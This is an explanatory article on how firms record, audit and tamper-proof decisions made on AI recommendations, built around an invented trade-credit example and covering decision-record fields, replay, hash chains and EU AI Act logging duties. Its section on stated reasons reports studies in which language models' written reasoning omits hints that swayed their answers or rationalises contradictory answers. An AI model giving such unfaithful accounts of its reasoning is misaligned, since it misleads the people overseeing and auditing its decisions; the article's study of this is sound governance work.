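# Logging, monitoring and reversing business decisions made on AI recommendations

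## What happens between an AI recommendation and its result

Many firms now take recommendations from artificial intelligence (AI) systems on ordinary business matters, such as what to charge, whom to lend to, how much stock to order and which applicants to interview. Some of these recommendations are wrong, and the firm often finds out only weeks or months after it has acted. Firms deal with this delay through logging, monitoring and reversal. Logging means storing what the system recommended and what the firm did in response. Monitoring means comparing the recommendations with what happened afterwards. Reversal means undoing or remedying actions the firm should not have taken.

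Firms needed to log, monitor and reverse decisions before AI, since people also give bad advice. An AI system mainly changes how many decisions one error can affect. A loan officer who misjudges a customer makes one bad loan, whereas a fault in a scoring system can recur in thousands of loans before the first falls due.

### From input data to later evidence

The sequence begins with input data, such as payment records, sales figures or CVs. Errors often enter here. James Alan Miller, writing for TechTarget, gives the example of a customer account that looks active in one company system while another system holds a compliance block on it. An AI system that never reads the block will treat the customer as sound. Correcting the record is easy at this stage because the firm hasn't committed to anything yet, but the department that keeps the record may never see how the AI system uses it.

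The system uses the inputs to produce a recommendation, which is an output that proposes a business action. Until someone or something acts on it, the firm can discard it without having to undo anything. The next person to handle it may know less than the file contains, because the system has reduced the file to a score, a ranking or a short summary. Miller points out that a recruiter who makes the final choice from such a summary may not be working from what the candidate actually said. Firms also often know little about the system itself, since they buy many of these systems from suppliers. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of UK financial firms relied on deep technical understanding for the AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from outside.

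The decision is the acceptance, change or rejection of the recommendation, by a person or by an automatic rule. Making it places responsibility on the firm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes managing the risks of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as propose them) as a job shared among developers, deploying firms, cloud providers and open-source projects. Legal responsibility is harder to share. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), UK regulators stated in October 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the deploying organisation's duty to comply with the law, and that using an outside supplier does not transfer responsibility for what the agent does. Responsibility within the firm can be less clear. In a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at large companies,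 reported in Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), 37% said that AI had confused who owns a decision. The decision's owner can still withdraw it until it is carried out.

The action is what the firm then does in the world or in its own systems, such as making a payment, placing an order or dismissing an employee. Other people and systems then begin to rely on it. A supplier buys material for the order, the dismissed employee takes another job, and a second computer system may base further decisions on a record the action changed. *Remediation*, Vanlightly's essay on recovering from the errors of AI agents, gives the example of an email, which can't be undone once the wrong recipient has read it. A deleted file can be restored if a backup exists, so whether an action can be reversed depends partly on what the firm prepared beforehand.

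The result is what follows from the action, such as whether the stock sells or the borrower repays. Later evidence includes results, but also information that can arrive well before them, such as a credit agency's correction to a file or an auditor's discovery that a customer's accounts were false. Contradicting evidence is any later evidence that counts against the recommendation or an input it relied on. A bad result alone may not qualify, since a forecast that 2% of borrowers will default already allows for some defaults. By this stage, the firm has more information than at any earlier point, but it can reverse less of what it has done.

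### Advice, bulk approval and autonomous action

Firms connect recommendations to actions in three main ways. Under *advice*, the system proposes and a person decides each case, with time to look at the evidence and authority to refuse. Under *bulk approval*, a person signs off a whole list of recommendations at once. Under *autonomous action*, the system carries out its own recommendations within rules and limits that someone chose when the firm switched it on.

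Bulk approval and advice both leave a person's name beside the decision, but somebody who approves several hundred lines at once has seldom judged each case, and may have checked only the total and a few odd entries. People can also accept advice without judging the case. In the survey that Help Net Security covers, 45% of respondents believed that their people use AI output without checking whether it is accurate or suitable. Gulf News' *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* describes a poll in which 72% of data executives said they would approve critical decisions by AI agents even when they could not review the reasons. Beliefs about colleagues and statements of willingness are weaker evidence than watching people at work. Still, a firm that finds an approval on file has good reason to ask what the approver looked at.

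Estimates of how far firms have moved towards autonomous action depend heavily on what a survey counts. The most useful breakdown comes from the latest AI survey by two UK financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the figures for the 105 firms that answered in full, in overlapping categories. Of these firms, 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% had systems that execute actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes within the coming year.

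In surveys across other industries, the share of respondents who say agents make decisions ranges from 10% to nearly 90%. EY's first *Trust in Agentic AI* survey (2026) covered 1,754 senior leaders whose organisations already use agents, of whom 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions and 21% let them initiate financial transactions. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* reports a Tata Consultancy Services study in which only 10% let agents decide in several business functions without human approval. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of respondents said agents play "some decision-making role", which could include giving advice. Differences in wording probably explain more of this spread than real differences between firms. Broad autonomy looks rare, but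 action within fixed rules looks common, at 46% in UK finance and more than half in the survey of 3,600 decision-makers, which also counted processes that run to the end with no human approval.

The trend is harder to establish because the regulators' previous survey counted AI use cases, while the new 2% figure counts firms. The Stack reported that one in 50 use cases in the previous survey involved fully autonomous decision-making. Regulators expect more delegation. The FCA, explaining the purpose of a review of retail finance, foresees AI that initiates transactions and carries out decisions within agreed parameters. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*.

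### Outcome delay

Whichever arrangement a firm uses, it has to wait before it can observe the result of an action. This wait is called the outcome delay, and it varies greatly between kinds of decisions.

A web shop that tests a new price sees the first purchases within hours, but even there the early figures are incomplete. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) examines records of about 16 million clicks from the advertising company Criteo and estimates how much the data available at a given time reveal about whether clicks lead to a sale. After 12 hours, the data held 0.24 of the roughly 0.53 nats (a unit of information) needed to settle every case, or about 45%. After 30 days, they held 0.52. An early purchase is conclusive, but visitors who have not yet bought may still come back, so a shop that counts them all as lost will underestimate its sales.

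The result of a loan decision takes months to appear, and *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) lists loan default among the results that appear long after the decision. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the delay at several days for most card fraud and at months to years for insurance claims. A firm that judges new staff at their first annual review must wait a year to learn whether its recruitment system chose well, and by then it may have used the same system to fill many other posts.

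Some results never arrive. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) lists this possibility alongside immediate results and results with a finite delay. A bank that refuses a loan applicant does not learn whether that person would have repaid, so its AI system could turn away good customers for years without producing a visible loss.

Delay matters more because firms usually keep acting while they wait for results. A firm that takes *r* actions a week, each with an outcome delay of *d* weeks, will have taken *r* × *d* actions by the time it sees the first result, unless it runs out of cases sooner. All of those actions rest on the forecast alone. Firms' controls are poorly suited to this. Lewis Silkin notes that the UK financial firms reported stronger controls before deployment than after it, with ongoing monitoring and periodic review significantly less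 common than human approval and pre-deployment checks.

### An invented example: 2,000 credit limits

In this fictional example, a distributor sells to trade customers on credit and limits how much each may owe. Its AI system recommends raising the limits of 2,000 customers by €10,000 each and predicts that 2% of these customers will default within 13 weeks. The distributor raises 200 limits a week for ten weeks. Its credit manager approves each week's list in bulk; reading the files would take her almost 17 hours a week at five minutes a customer.

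The limits come up for renewal every 13 weeks. Each increase earns the distributor €350 in margin per term, and each default costs it the whole €10,000. If the prediction holds, 40 of the 2,000 customers (2%) default in their first term. The distributor loses €400,000 on them, earns €700,000 across all the increases and ends €300,000 ahead. It breaks even at 70 defaults, a rate of 3.5% (€350 divided by €10,000), so the gain disappears if the prediction is 1.5 percentage points too low. Each percentage point above 3.5% costs the distributor another €200,000 a term.

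The distributor learns whether a customer has defaulted only when that customer's 13-week term ends, which is in week 14 for the customers of week 1. At 200 increases a week, the distributor could have made 2,600 increases in those 13 weeks, more than the entire programme.

| Week | Limits raised so far | Extra credit granted so far | Customers with a known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | €2 million | 0 |
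| 5 | 1,000 | €10 million | 0 |
| 10 | 2,000 | €20 million | 0 |
| 14 | 2,000 | €20 million | 200 |
| 18 | 2,000 | €20 million | 1,000 |
| 23 | 2,000 | €20 million | 2,000 |

In week 14, the distributor has already raised the limits of all the customers but has results for only a tenth of them. The prediction implies about four defaults among those first 200 customers, so few that the actual number could differ considerably by chance.

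If the first results look bad, what should the distributor have recorded in weeks 1 to 10 to show which data the prediction was based on and what the credit manager saw when she approved the lists? What should have stopped the programme while limits were still going up and before any results were in? And what can the distributor take back from customers who may already have bought goods on the new credit?

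## What a decision record must contain

In the trade-credit example, the first results arrive in week 14. By then the credit manager will have forgotten most of what was on the first lists, and colleagues will have updated many of the customer files. Anyone checking whether the recommendations were sound will depend on what the distributor stored at the time. A decision record is this stored evidence for one recommendation, the decision on it and the actions that followed.

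### Operational logs and decision records

A decision record is for people who must later judge a decision, such as an auditor, a manager or a court. It differs from the operational log that most business software keeps, which lists technical events such as requests, response times and errors so that engineers can find and repair faults.

A log that is complete enough for an engineer can still be of little use to a judge. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that sends a message. An engineer may be able to confirm from the tool history that the message went out, but a manager investigating a complaint about it also needs to know whose request authorised sending it to that recipient, which company policy allowed the message and who can retract it. TechTarget similarly distinguishes an audit trail, which covers what happened and who did it, from a decision trail,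 which also covers the available evidence and what the reviewer actually saw.

Basic logging takes little work. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up a tracing tool for its language models in about 32 person-hours. Its developers could then follow each call to a model and diagnose errors that customers reported. But the log identified only the client organisation, not the person who had checked a result. To record that person, the company would have had to change its login and logging systems, which might have reduced privacy.

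Firms may not need separate software for decision records. *Traccia* (2026) presents a platform that adds model identifiers, reviewers' names and their comments to the technical data that running software already sends out. Evidence scattered across several places is a harder problem. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) compares more than 25 formats for logging automated decisions and finds none that covers the model's output, the business rules, the links between systems and the human authorisation together. The paper argues for its own format, but the scattering it describes is familiar. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose mortgage assistant leads a customer towards an unsuitable product. When the complaint arrives months later,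 investigators have to piece together the model version, the prompts and the approvals from configuration files, engineering logs and email threads.

### Reconstruction and replay

Reconstruction means using stored evidence to show what happened. Replay means running the system again on the same inputs to get the same output. Replay is easy for a fixed rule, such as "refuse any customer with an invoice more than 60 days late", and also explains the result, but it often fails with language models.

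One cause is random sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>* and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

*T* is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws the next token at random, using these probabilities. Suppose the only candidates are "raise", with a score of 2, and "hold", with a score of 1. The model will write "hold" in about 27% of runs at a temperature of 1, and in fewer than 1% at 0.2. Each token influences the ones after it, so one different draw can lead to a different recommendation.

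A temperature of zero removes the random draw, but outputs can still vary. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In an example from Suiche's *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) comes out as 0.1. Suppliers' servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the calculation. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025), say that outputs vary mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, changes. In their test, according to Suiche, 1,000 identical requests to one large model produced 80 different outputs.

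The firm may also have lost the prompt or model it needs for a replay, because staff edit prompts and suppliers update or withdraw models. A distributor that investigates its week 1 recommendations in week 14 may no longer have access to the model that made them.

Even a successful replay can't establish which output the credit manager received, or what else was on her screen. Repeated runs can establish whether a system is stable enough to use. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) proposes tests of this kind for finance, under which citations must match exactly but figures from queries on profit-and-loss data may differ by up to 5%. If the distributor reruns a case 100 times and gets "hold" 30 times, the original "raise" was a fragile recommendation.

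A reviewer has to be able to assess a decision record without rerunning the workflow or consulting live systems. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) sets this standard for records of who authorised what. The firm also has to record its reasons when it makes the decision. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) cites work by Kalinin and colleagues, who reconstructed microscopy sessions from instrument traces but could not fully recover the reasons for the decisions.

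### The fields and what each can establish

The record should contain a copy of the inputs as the system read them. Many systems store only a pointer, such as "customer file 0583". If staff update that file after the decision, an auditor who opens it later will see different data from what the system read. With a copy, the auditor can establish whether the system worked from wrong data or drew a poor conclusion from correct data. For confidential documents, *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) suggests storing a hash, which is a short code computed from the document's contents that changes if the contents change. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that a given copy is the one the system read. The firm must still keep a copy of the document, because nobody can rebuild it from the hash.

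It also helps to record the condition of the inputs. Solozobov's format includes the fraction of expected inputs that were present, the age of the oldest one and any known defects. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) also separates the facts that materially governed an action from those the system merely retrieved. This is easy with explicit rules, but with a language model the firm usually knows which documents the system retrieved and can't directly tell which of them influenced the action.

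Recording the model version, prompt and settings lets an auditor establish whether bad recommendations share a technical cause. If the distributor changed the prompt in week 5 and most of the later defaults come from limits it raised after that, the new prompt is worth examining. Ojewale and colleagues would include the sampling settings, the sources the system can search and its safety filters. They ask only for enough detail to tell whether a change in configuration could plausibly explain a change in results. A firm that buys its system has to get the version number from the supplier, preferably with every output.

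The record should contain the system's output word for word, before anyone edits it, together with any uncertainty the system reported. A recommendation with a 2% default probability and one with a 6% probability may both read "raise the limit", although the distributor expects to lose money on the second. If the system gave no probability or range, the firm should note that, so that nobody later mistakes a bare recommendation for a confident one. Solozobov adds the date of the last calibration, when someone compared the system's confidence with actual results.

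The record needs to include the alternatives, because an auditor can fault a decision only by comparing it with something else the firm could have done. Solozobov includes a field for them but warns that neural networks keep no list of the options they considered. The firm can still list the options it had. The distributor, for example, could have kept a customer's old limit or raised it by €5,000. If the system assessed only the €10,000 increase, the firm should record that, because it means nobody compared the increase with anything else. Asking a language model months later which alternatives it considered only generates new text, which is not evidence about the original run.

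For the human review, the firm should keep the screen or list the reviewer saw, any changes, the approval and the time between opening and approving. Solozobov's format requires a name or code, a reason and both versions of the output whenever a person overrides the system. Approvals should be recorded just as carefully, because in a bulk process far more recommendations are approved unchanged than overridden. If the credit manager opens a list of 200 customers and approves it 12 minutes later, she has spent an average of 3.6 seconds on each. The auditor can conclude that she did not read the files, but a long review time would not prove that she did, because she may have left the list open while doing something else.

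The record needs a separate entry for the resulting action, taken from the system that carried it out, because the action can differ from the one approved. For example, a clerk may type the wrong limit, or a payment system may reject a transfer. The entry should give the time, the exact change and any notice to the customer, so that the auditor can establish what the firm committed itself to.

Finally, identifiers should link the recommendation, the approval, the action and any later decision that relied on them, so that the firm can trace what else an error affected. When the credit manager approves 200 recommendations in bulk, all 200 records should carry the same approval number. Otherwise, an auditor could mistake the bulk approval for 200 separate judgements.

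### When a fact was true and when the firm learned it

Information about a customer changes after the decision, and ordinary databases often overwrite the old entry with the new one. Bitemporal recording stores both the date each fact became true and the date the firm learned it, and adds new entries without deleting earlier ones.

Suppose the distributor raises the limit of customer 0583, a fictional roofing company, on 20 January 2026, in week 3 of the programme. Four weeks later, a credit agency corrects its report on the company.

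| How customer 0583 pays other suppliers | True from | Distributor learned it |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 1 October 2025 | 12 January 2026 |
| More than 30 days late | 8 January 2026 | 16 February 2026 |

If the distributor kept only the date in the middle column, an auditor would see that the customer was already paying late on 20 January and might blame the credit manager for ignoring it. The two dates together show that she could not have known this from the agency's report. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, and recording when the firm learned each fact helps counter that tendency.

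Keeping only the date in the right-hand column would mislead readers in the opposite direction. The late payments would look like bad luck that began in February, after a sound decision, even though the recommendation relied on an input that was already false.

With *d* for the date of the decision, *v* for the date a fact became true and *k* for the date the firm learned it, an auditor can sort any unfavourable fact as follows:

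- If *k* ≤ *d*, the firm had the information and has to explain why it acted anyway.
- If *v* ≤ *d* < *k*, the fact was true but unknown. The auditor can ask whether a reasonable check would have uncovered it.
- If both *v* and *k* are later than *d*, the situation changed after the decision, which may have been sound when the firm made it.

Customer 0583 belongs in the middle group. But "the firm learned it" can be ambiguous. If a sales representative heard about the late payments on 15 January and told nobody, the distributor had the information but its AI system did not. Larger firms should therefore store the date each relevant department or system received a fact.

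### The predicted result and the evidence against it

Logs usually lack two fields that a firm will want once results come in. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in firms' compliance with the EU's AI Act, checks logs for the AI system, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator and risk flags. These six fields may not tell an auditor what the firm expected to happen.

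The first missing field is the predicted result, with a date for checking it. The prediction has to be specific enough to turn out wrong. "A 1.6% chance of default by 21 April" can be tested, whereas "low risk" is compatible with almost any outcome. One customer's default would not refute the 1.6% figure, but the distributor can add up the predicted probabilities for any group and compare the total with the group's actual defaults. For 150 roofing companies at 1.6% each, it should expect 2.4 defaults. Solozobov's format stores the model's prediction and confidence but has no core field for the date for checking them. Without a date and a named person, the check depends on someone remembering to make it, which is more likely after a conspicuous loss. The firm would then review its failures much more often than its successes and get a distorted picture of the system.

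The second missing field is the evidence that would count against the recommendation, written down before the action. For a credit limit, this might be proof that the customer was already paying other suppliers late. People who have approved something have a motive to explain away bad news about it, but a fact they earlier agreed would matter is harder to dismiss. Staff can also use the list to know what to look for during the outcome delay. For example, the agency's correction on customer 0583 arrives nine weeks before the company's 13-week term ends.

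One list can serve all customers of the same type, with additions for unusual cases, so nobody has to write 2,000 separate lists. A more serious concern than the workload is that staff will treat the list as complete and disregard anything missing from it. The field should therefore allow for other evidence, and the firm should add to the list when a surprise occurs.

Firms should also check any list that a language model writes, because it may include plausible warning signs that have no bearing on the model's recommendation. The distributor can test this by changing one input, for instance from "on time" to "more than 30 days late", and running the case again several times. If the system recommends the increase as often as before, either late payment matters less than the list suggests or the system does not give it enough weight.

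### A complete record from the trade-credit example

In the record below, a scoring model estimates the risk and a language model adds a one-sentence explanation for the credit manager. Everything except the last row dates from January.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Recommendation R-0583; approval A-03, covering 200 customers; action L-0583 |
| Inputs, stored as copies | The customer's last 24 invoices, paid four days late on average; orders up 12% in a year; agency report received 12 January: pays other suppliers on time |
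| Known gaps | No annual accounts since June 2025 |
| Model, prompt and settings | Scoring model 4.2; explanation model 2.1, prompt version 17, temperature 0.2 |
| Output | Raise limit from €30,000 to €40,000 |
| Stated uncertainty | 1.6% probability of default within 13 weeks; no range given |
| Generated explanation | "Steady payments and growing orders support a higher limit." |
| Alternatives | Keep €30,000; raise to €35,000. The system assessed neither |
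| What the reviewer saw | List of 200 names with new limits, probabilities and explanations; no agency reports |
| Decision | Credit manager approved the whole list unchanged on 20 January 2026, 12 minutes after opening it |
| Action | Accounts system changed the limit at 17:05 on 20 January; email told the customer the next morning |
| Predicted result | No default by 21 April 2026; expected gain of €190 |
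| Review | Credit controller, 21 April 2026 |
| Evidence that would count against it | Payments to other suppliers more than 30 days late on 20 January; loss of a buyer worth over a third of sales; other evidence of similar weight |
| Added on 16 February | Corrected agency report: more than 30 days late since 8 January |

The expected gain is the €350 margin minus 1.6% of €10,000. The distributor adds the February entry as a linked record and leaves the January entries untouched, as Solozobov recommends for any information that arrives after a decision.

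From this record, an auditor can tell that the system's input was wrong, that the agency supplied the error and that the credit manager could not have noticed it. The auditor can also see that the manager would probably have missed even a visible warning in the agency's report, because the list did not include the reports. The correction matches the first item of listed evidence and arrives at the start of week 7, when the distributor still has 800 limits to raise.

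### Stated reasons as evidence

In this example, the generated explanation can't be the reason for the recommendation, because one model calculated the risk and another wrote the explanation. When a single language model does both, the connection is closer but still uncertain. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what led to the output.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Similarly, a salesperson's note calling a customer important might sway a credit system's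 recommendation while the explanation discusses only payment history.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested models for contradictions without planting hints. Models were asked pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such rationalisation was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did far worse on tests with planted hints, so a low rate on one test doesn't prove that a model's stated reasoning is faithful in general.

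Other evidence favours written reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with hints too complicated to use without working through them. The models' reasoning then almost always revealed their use of the hint. Written reasoning seems most informative when the model needs it to do the task, as in a long calculation, and least informative when a simple cue can sway the answer, as in many business recommendations. All three studies used models that have since been replaced, and none tested business decisions, so the percentages may not apply to a current credit system.

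A firm should still keep the text. It is good evidence of what the system produced and, if the reviewer saw it, of the information she had when she decided. It may contain factual claims that an auditor can check, and it can suggest where to look for an error. It should not count as proof that the stated factors caused the recommendation, or that no other factor did. To investigate causes, the firm has to change the inputs and compare the outputs, which requires saved inputs and a model that still runs.

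### Two proposals and their evaluation

Two proposals from 2026 would add to the record, one covering the AI system's history and the other its interactions with people. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail for a language model's full lifecycle, from the choice of training data to deployment, monitoring and incidents. The trail records each event's time, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Alongside technical changes, it records approvals and waivers (permissions to depart from a normal control), each with an owner and a reason.

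A trail like this mainly covers the system and contains little about individual customers. The distributor could learn from it that model 4.2 was installed in week 2, who approved the change and which tests the model had passed. It would also need the decision records to identify the customers that model 4.2 had scored. The evaluation so far consists of a small working software library and two invented scenarios, one about the bank's mortgage assistant and the other about a tool that drafts medical notes. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events but doesn't prove that one caused another.

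*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), notes that many failures come from how people and AI systems work together, and a log of inputs and outputs can miss these failures. The paper proposes a record that covers transfers of authority, points where a person should have exercised oversight, attempts to repair misunderstandings, signs of what the exchange was grounded in, and the owner of the final decision. The record also compares the system's declared role with its observed one. In the trade-credit example, the system's declared role is to advise, but if the credit manager approves all 2,000 recommendations unchanged at 3.6 seconds each, the system is in practice setting the limits.

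The paper applies its format to an invented hiring process and to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong advice from its website chatbot. These examples show what the extra fields would capture, but not whether they would help investigators reach better conclusions. The paper's claim that ordinary logs don't satisfy the AI Act's logging article is also open to dispute. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reads the article more narrowly, and *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) considers the Act's article on human oversight a stronger basis for detailed records. Whichever reading is right, a firm may want to know how its staff use recommendations.

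Tests of related designs have also concentrated on the software. Solozobov assessed on paper whether his format could keep up with high volumes of decisions. Nakrani found that his system took about 22 microseconds to record an event, but he assumed that whoever records an event does so honestly. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, reports reconstructing evidence in every trial of a reference implementation, but leaves tests on live agents to later work. The closest evidence on human auditors comes from research automation. Luo and colleagues, cited in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, found that failures in AI systems that do scientific work were often hard to detect from the finished paper, and that auditing was substantially more effective with full traces and code.

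A firm can test its own records. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) recommends asking for the full record of one specific case, as an inspector would. The distributor could do this in week 2 by picking a customer from the first list and giving the record to someone outside the credit department. If that person has to call the credit manager to ask what she saw or what result she expected, the record lacks a field, and the distributor can add it before the remaining eight weeks of increases.

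## Keeping records intact, long enough and lawfully

The distributor may first need its January records in April, when results start to arrive, and again years later in a court case. By then, someone may have had a reason to change them, or a routine clean-up may have deleted them. The distributor also can't keep everything forever, because data protection law requires firms to delete some personal information.

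### A hash chain in three records

A firm can make changes to its records detectable by storing in each new record a hash of the one before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed log format for AI agents, gives the formula as:

*prev_hash*(*N*) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(*record*(*N* − 1))))

JCS puts the previous record into a fixed layout, since even a stray space would change the hash. SHA-256, a standard function, then computes the hash, which is written as 64 hex characters. The first record has no predecessor, so its field for this hash stays empty.

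The table shows a chain of three records from the trade-credit example, with invented four-character hashes. Each record consists of its contents and the previous record's hash. The last column shows the hash an auditor gets by applying the hash function to both.

| Record | Contents | Hash of the previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer 0582, default risk 2.1% | none | 3fa1 |
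| 2 | Customer 0583, default risk 1.6% | 3fa1 | 9c07 |
| 3 | Customer 0584, default risk 1.9% | 9c07 | e62b |

Suppose customer 0583 defaults, and somebody at the distributor changes the 1.6% to 0.6% so that the supplier of the scoring model looks more to blame. An auditor who recomputes the hash of record 2 now gets 51d8, but record 3 still contains 9c07. The mismatch shows that one of the two records has changed.

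Someone who controls the whole log can hide the change by writing 51d8 into record 3. The hash of record 3 then changes from e62b to b390, but no later record contains the old value, so the chain looks sound again. In a longer chain, the forger has to recompute every hash after the altered record, which a computer can do very quickly.

Removing the last records is even easier, because if somebody deletes the last of three records, the first two still form a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026), a design for filtering what AI assistants see on shared screens, acknowledges this weakness in its hash chain.

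The remedy is to keep the latest hash somewhere the forger can't reach. If the distributor emails e62b to its outside auditor on the day of the approval, she can later detect both the rewritten chain, which ends in b390, and the shortened one, which ends in 9c07. The distributor could send her the latest hash each week, after that week's list. Records added since the last email would be unprotected, but there would never be more than 200.

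### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

To check one record against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor needs every record from that one onwards. A Merkle tree reduces this work. The distributor would hash each of its 2,000 records, then hash the results in pairs for 11 rounds until a single hash, the root, remained. An auditor who holds the root can then check one customer's record with 11 other hashes, without seeing any other customer's file.

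An outside witness is a person or service that signs and dates the latest hash with a key that nobody else holds. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a protocol for evidence about individual AI decisions, has the witness sign the length of the chain as well. The protocol does not accept a different key as sufficient proof of independence, because one person can control several keys. Even an independent witness could sign different versions of the chain for two auditors, who would discover this only by comparing what they had received.

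It also matters who writes the log. In the Internet Engineering Task Force draft *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the log's operator signs the entries, so an AI agent can't forge the record of its own actions.

None of these methods proves that the firm logged every event or that what it logged was true. Abak notes that anyone with a valid key can sign a false report or leave events out. The distributor's record for customer 0583 contained a false agency report from the start, and a hash chain would have preserved the error.

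Finding missing events requires a second source. The distributor could compare its decision records with the limit changes in its accounts system. If the system contains 2,000 changes and there are only 1,988 records, 12 limits went up without a record. Abak's protocol similarly checks the contents of an action by comparing a hash of what the firm authorised with a hash of what it carried out. This would catch a limit that a clerk mistyped, provided both entries were recorded honestly.

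### When a record is safely stored

A program that saves a record usually passes it to the operating system, which may hold it in memory for a moment before writing it to disk. If the computer crashes before the write finishes, the record is lost even though the program has already reported it as saved. A system can wait for the record to reach the disk before releasing a decision, which is slower, or release the decision sooner and risk losing the evidence. Beshane (2026) argues in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that no design can avoid this trade-off.

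Beshane's prototype returns each decision with a signed receipt showing whether the record had reached the disk. The tests ran on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four parallel processes.

| Storage before the decision is released | Median time per decision | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 0.9 microseconds | 1.7 million |
| Signed record, possibly still in memory | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
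| Signed record on disk | 16 milliseconds | about 242 |

With disk storage, the prototype handled about 243 decisions a second whether it ran one, four or eight processes, because it writes records one at a time to keep them in order. The median wait rose from 4 milliseconds with one process to 32 with eight. Sealing 100,000 records in a signed Merkle tree took 97 milliseconds.

At these speeds, the distributor could write all 2,000 records to disk in about eight seconds, so it has no reason to accept the risk of losing them. A payment company that makes thousands of decisions a second has to weigh that risk against the delay of writing each record to disk.

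A firm also has to decide what to do when it can't save a record. Beshane's prototype stops, because continuing would leave a gap in the numbering. The distributor could safely do the same, since a credit increase can wait a day. A hospital supplier might prefer to send an urgent order and reconstruct the record afterwards.

Beshane admits several limits. The tests used one machine and one simple set of text-matching rules, with no AI model. The receipt does not prove that a particular model produced the output. "On disk" depends on the hardware carrying out the command correctly, and does not mean that a second copy exists elsewhere. The prototype can't detect if someone restores the whole log to an earlier valid state, or if a key holder drops records before they are sealed. Beshane also reports that the released software for an earlier version did not reproduce the performance reported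 in its paper, which is a reason to be wary of untested claims about such systems.

Abak gives no figures for speed or storage. The evidence so far is about whether other people can implement the protocol. An outside programmer's checking software agreed with the expected result in 17 of 18 cases, and Abak attributes the one disagreement to an error in the expected result.

### What the EU AI Act requires

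The EU's AI Act contains three main duties on logs, all for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* covers design and requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring once the system is in use. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so a firm that uses AI in recruitment can't rely on it for a list of fields to include in a decision record.

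Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or have them developed, to keep the logs under their control. Article 26(6) places a similar duty on deployers, the firms that use the systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and, in certain cases, suspend its use.

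The deployer's duty covers only logs that the system generates automatically and that are under the deployer's control. These would not normally include the list a manager had on her screen or her reasons for approving it, so they are not a full decision record. If a supplier runs the system on its own servers, the firm should secure a right to copies of the logs in the contract.

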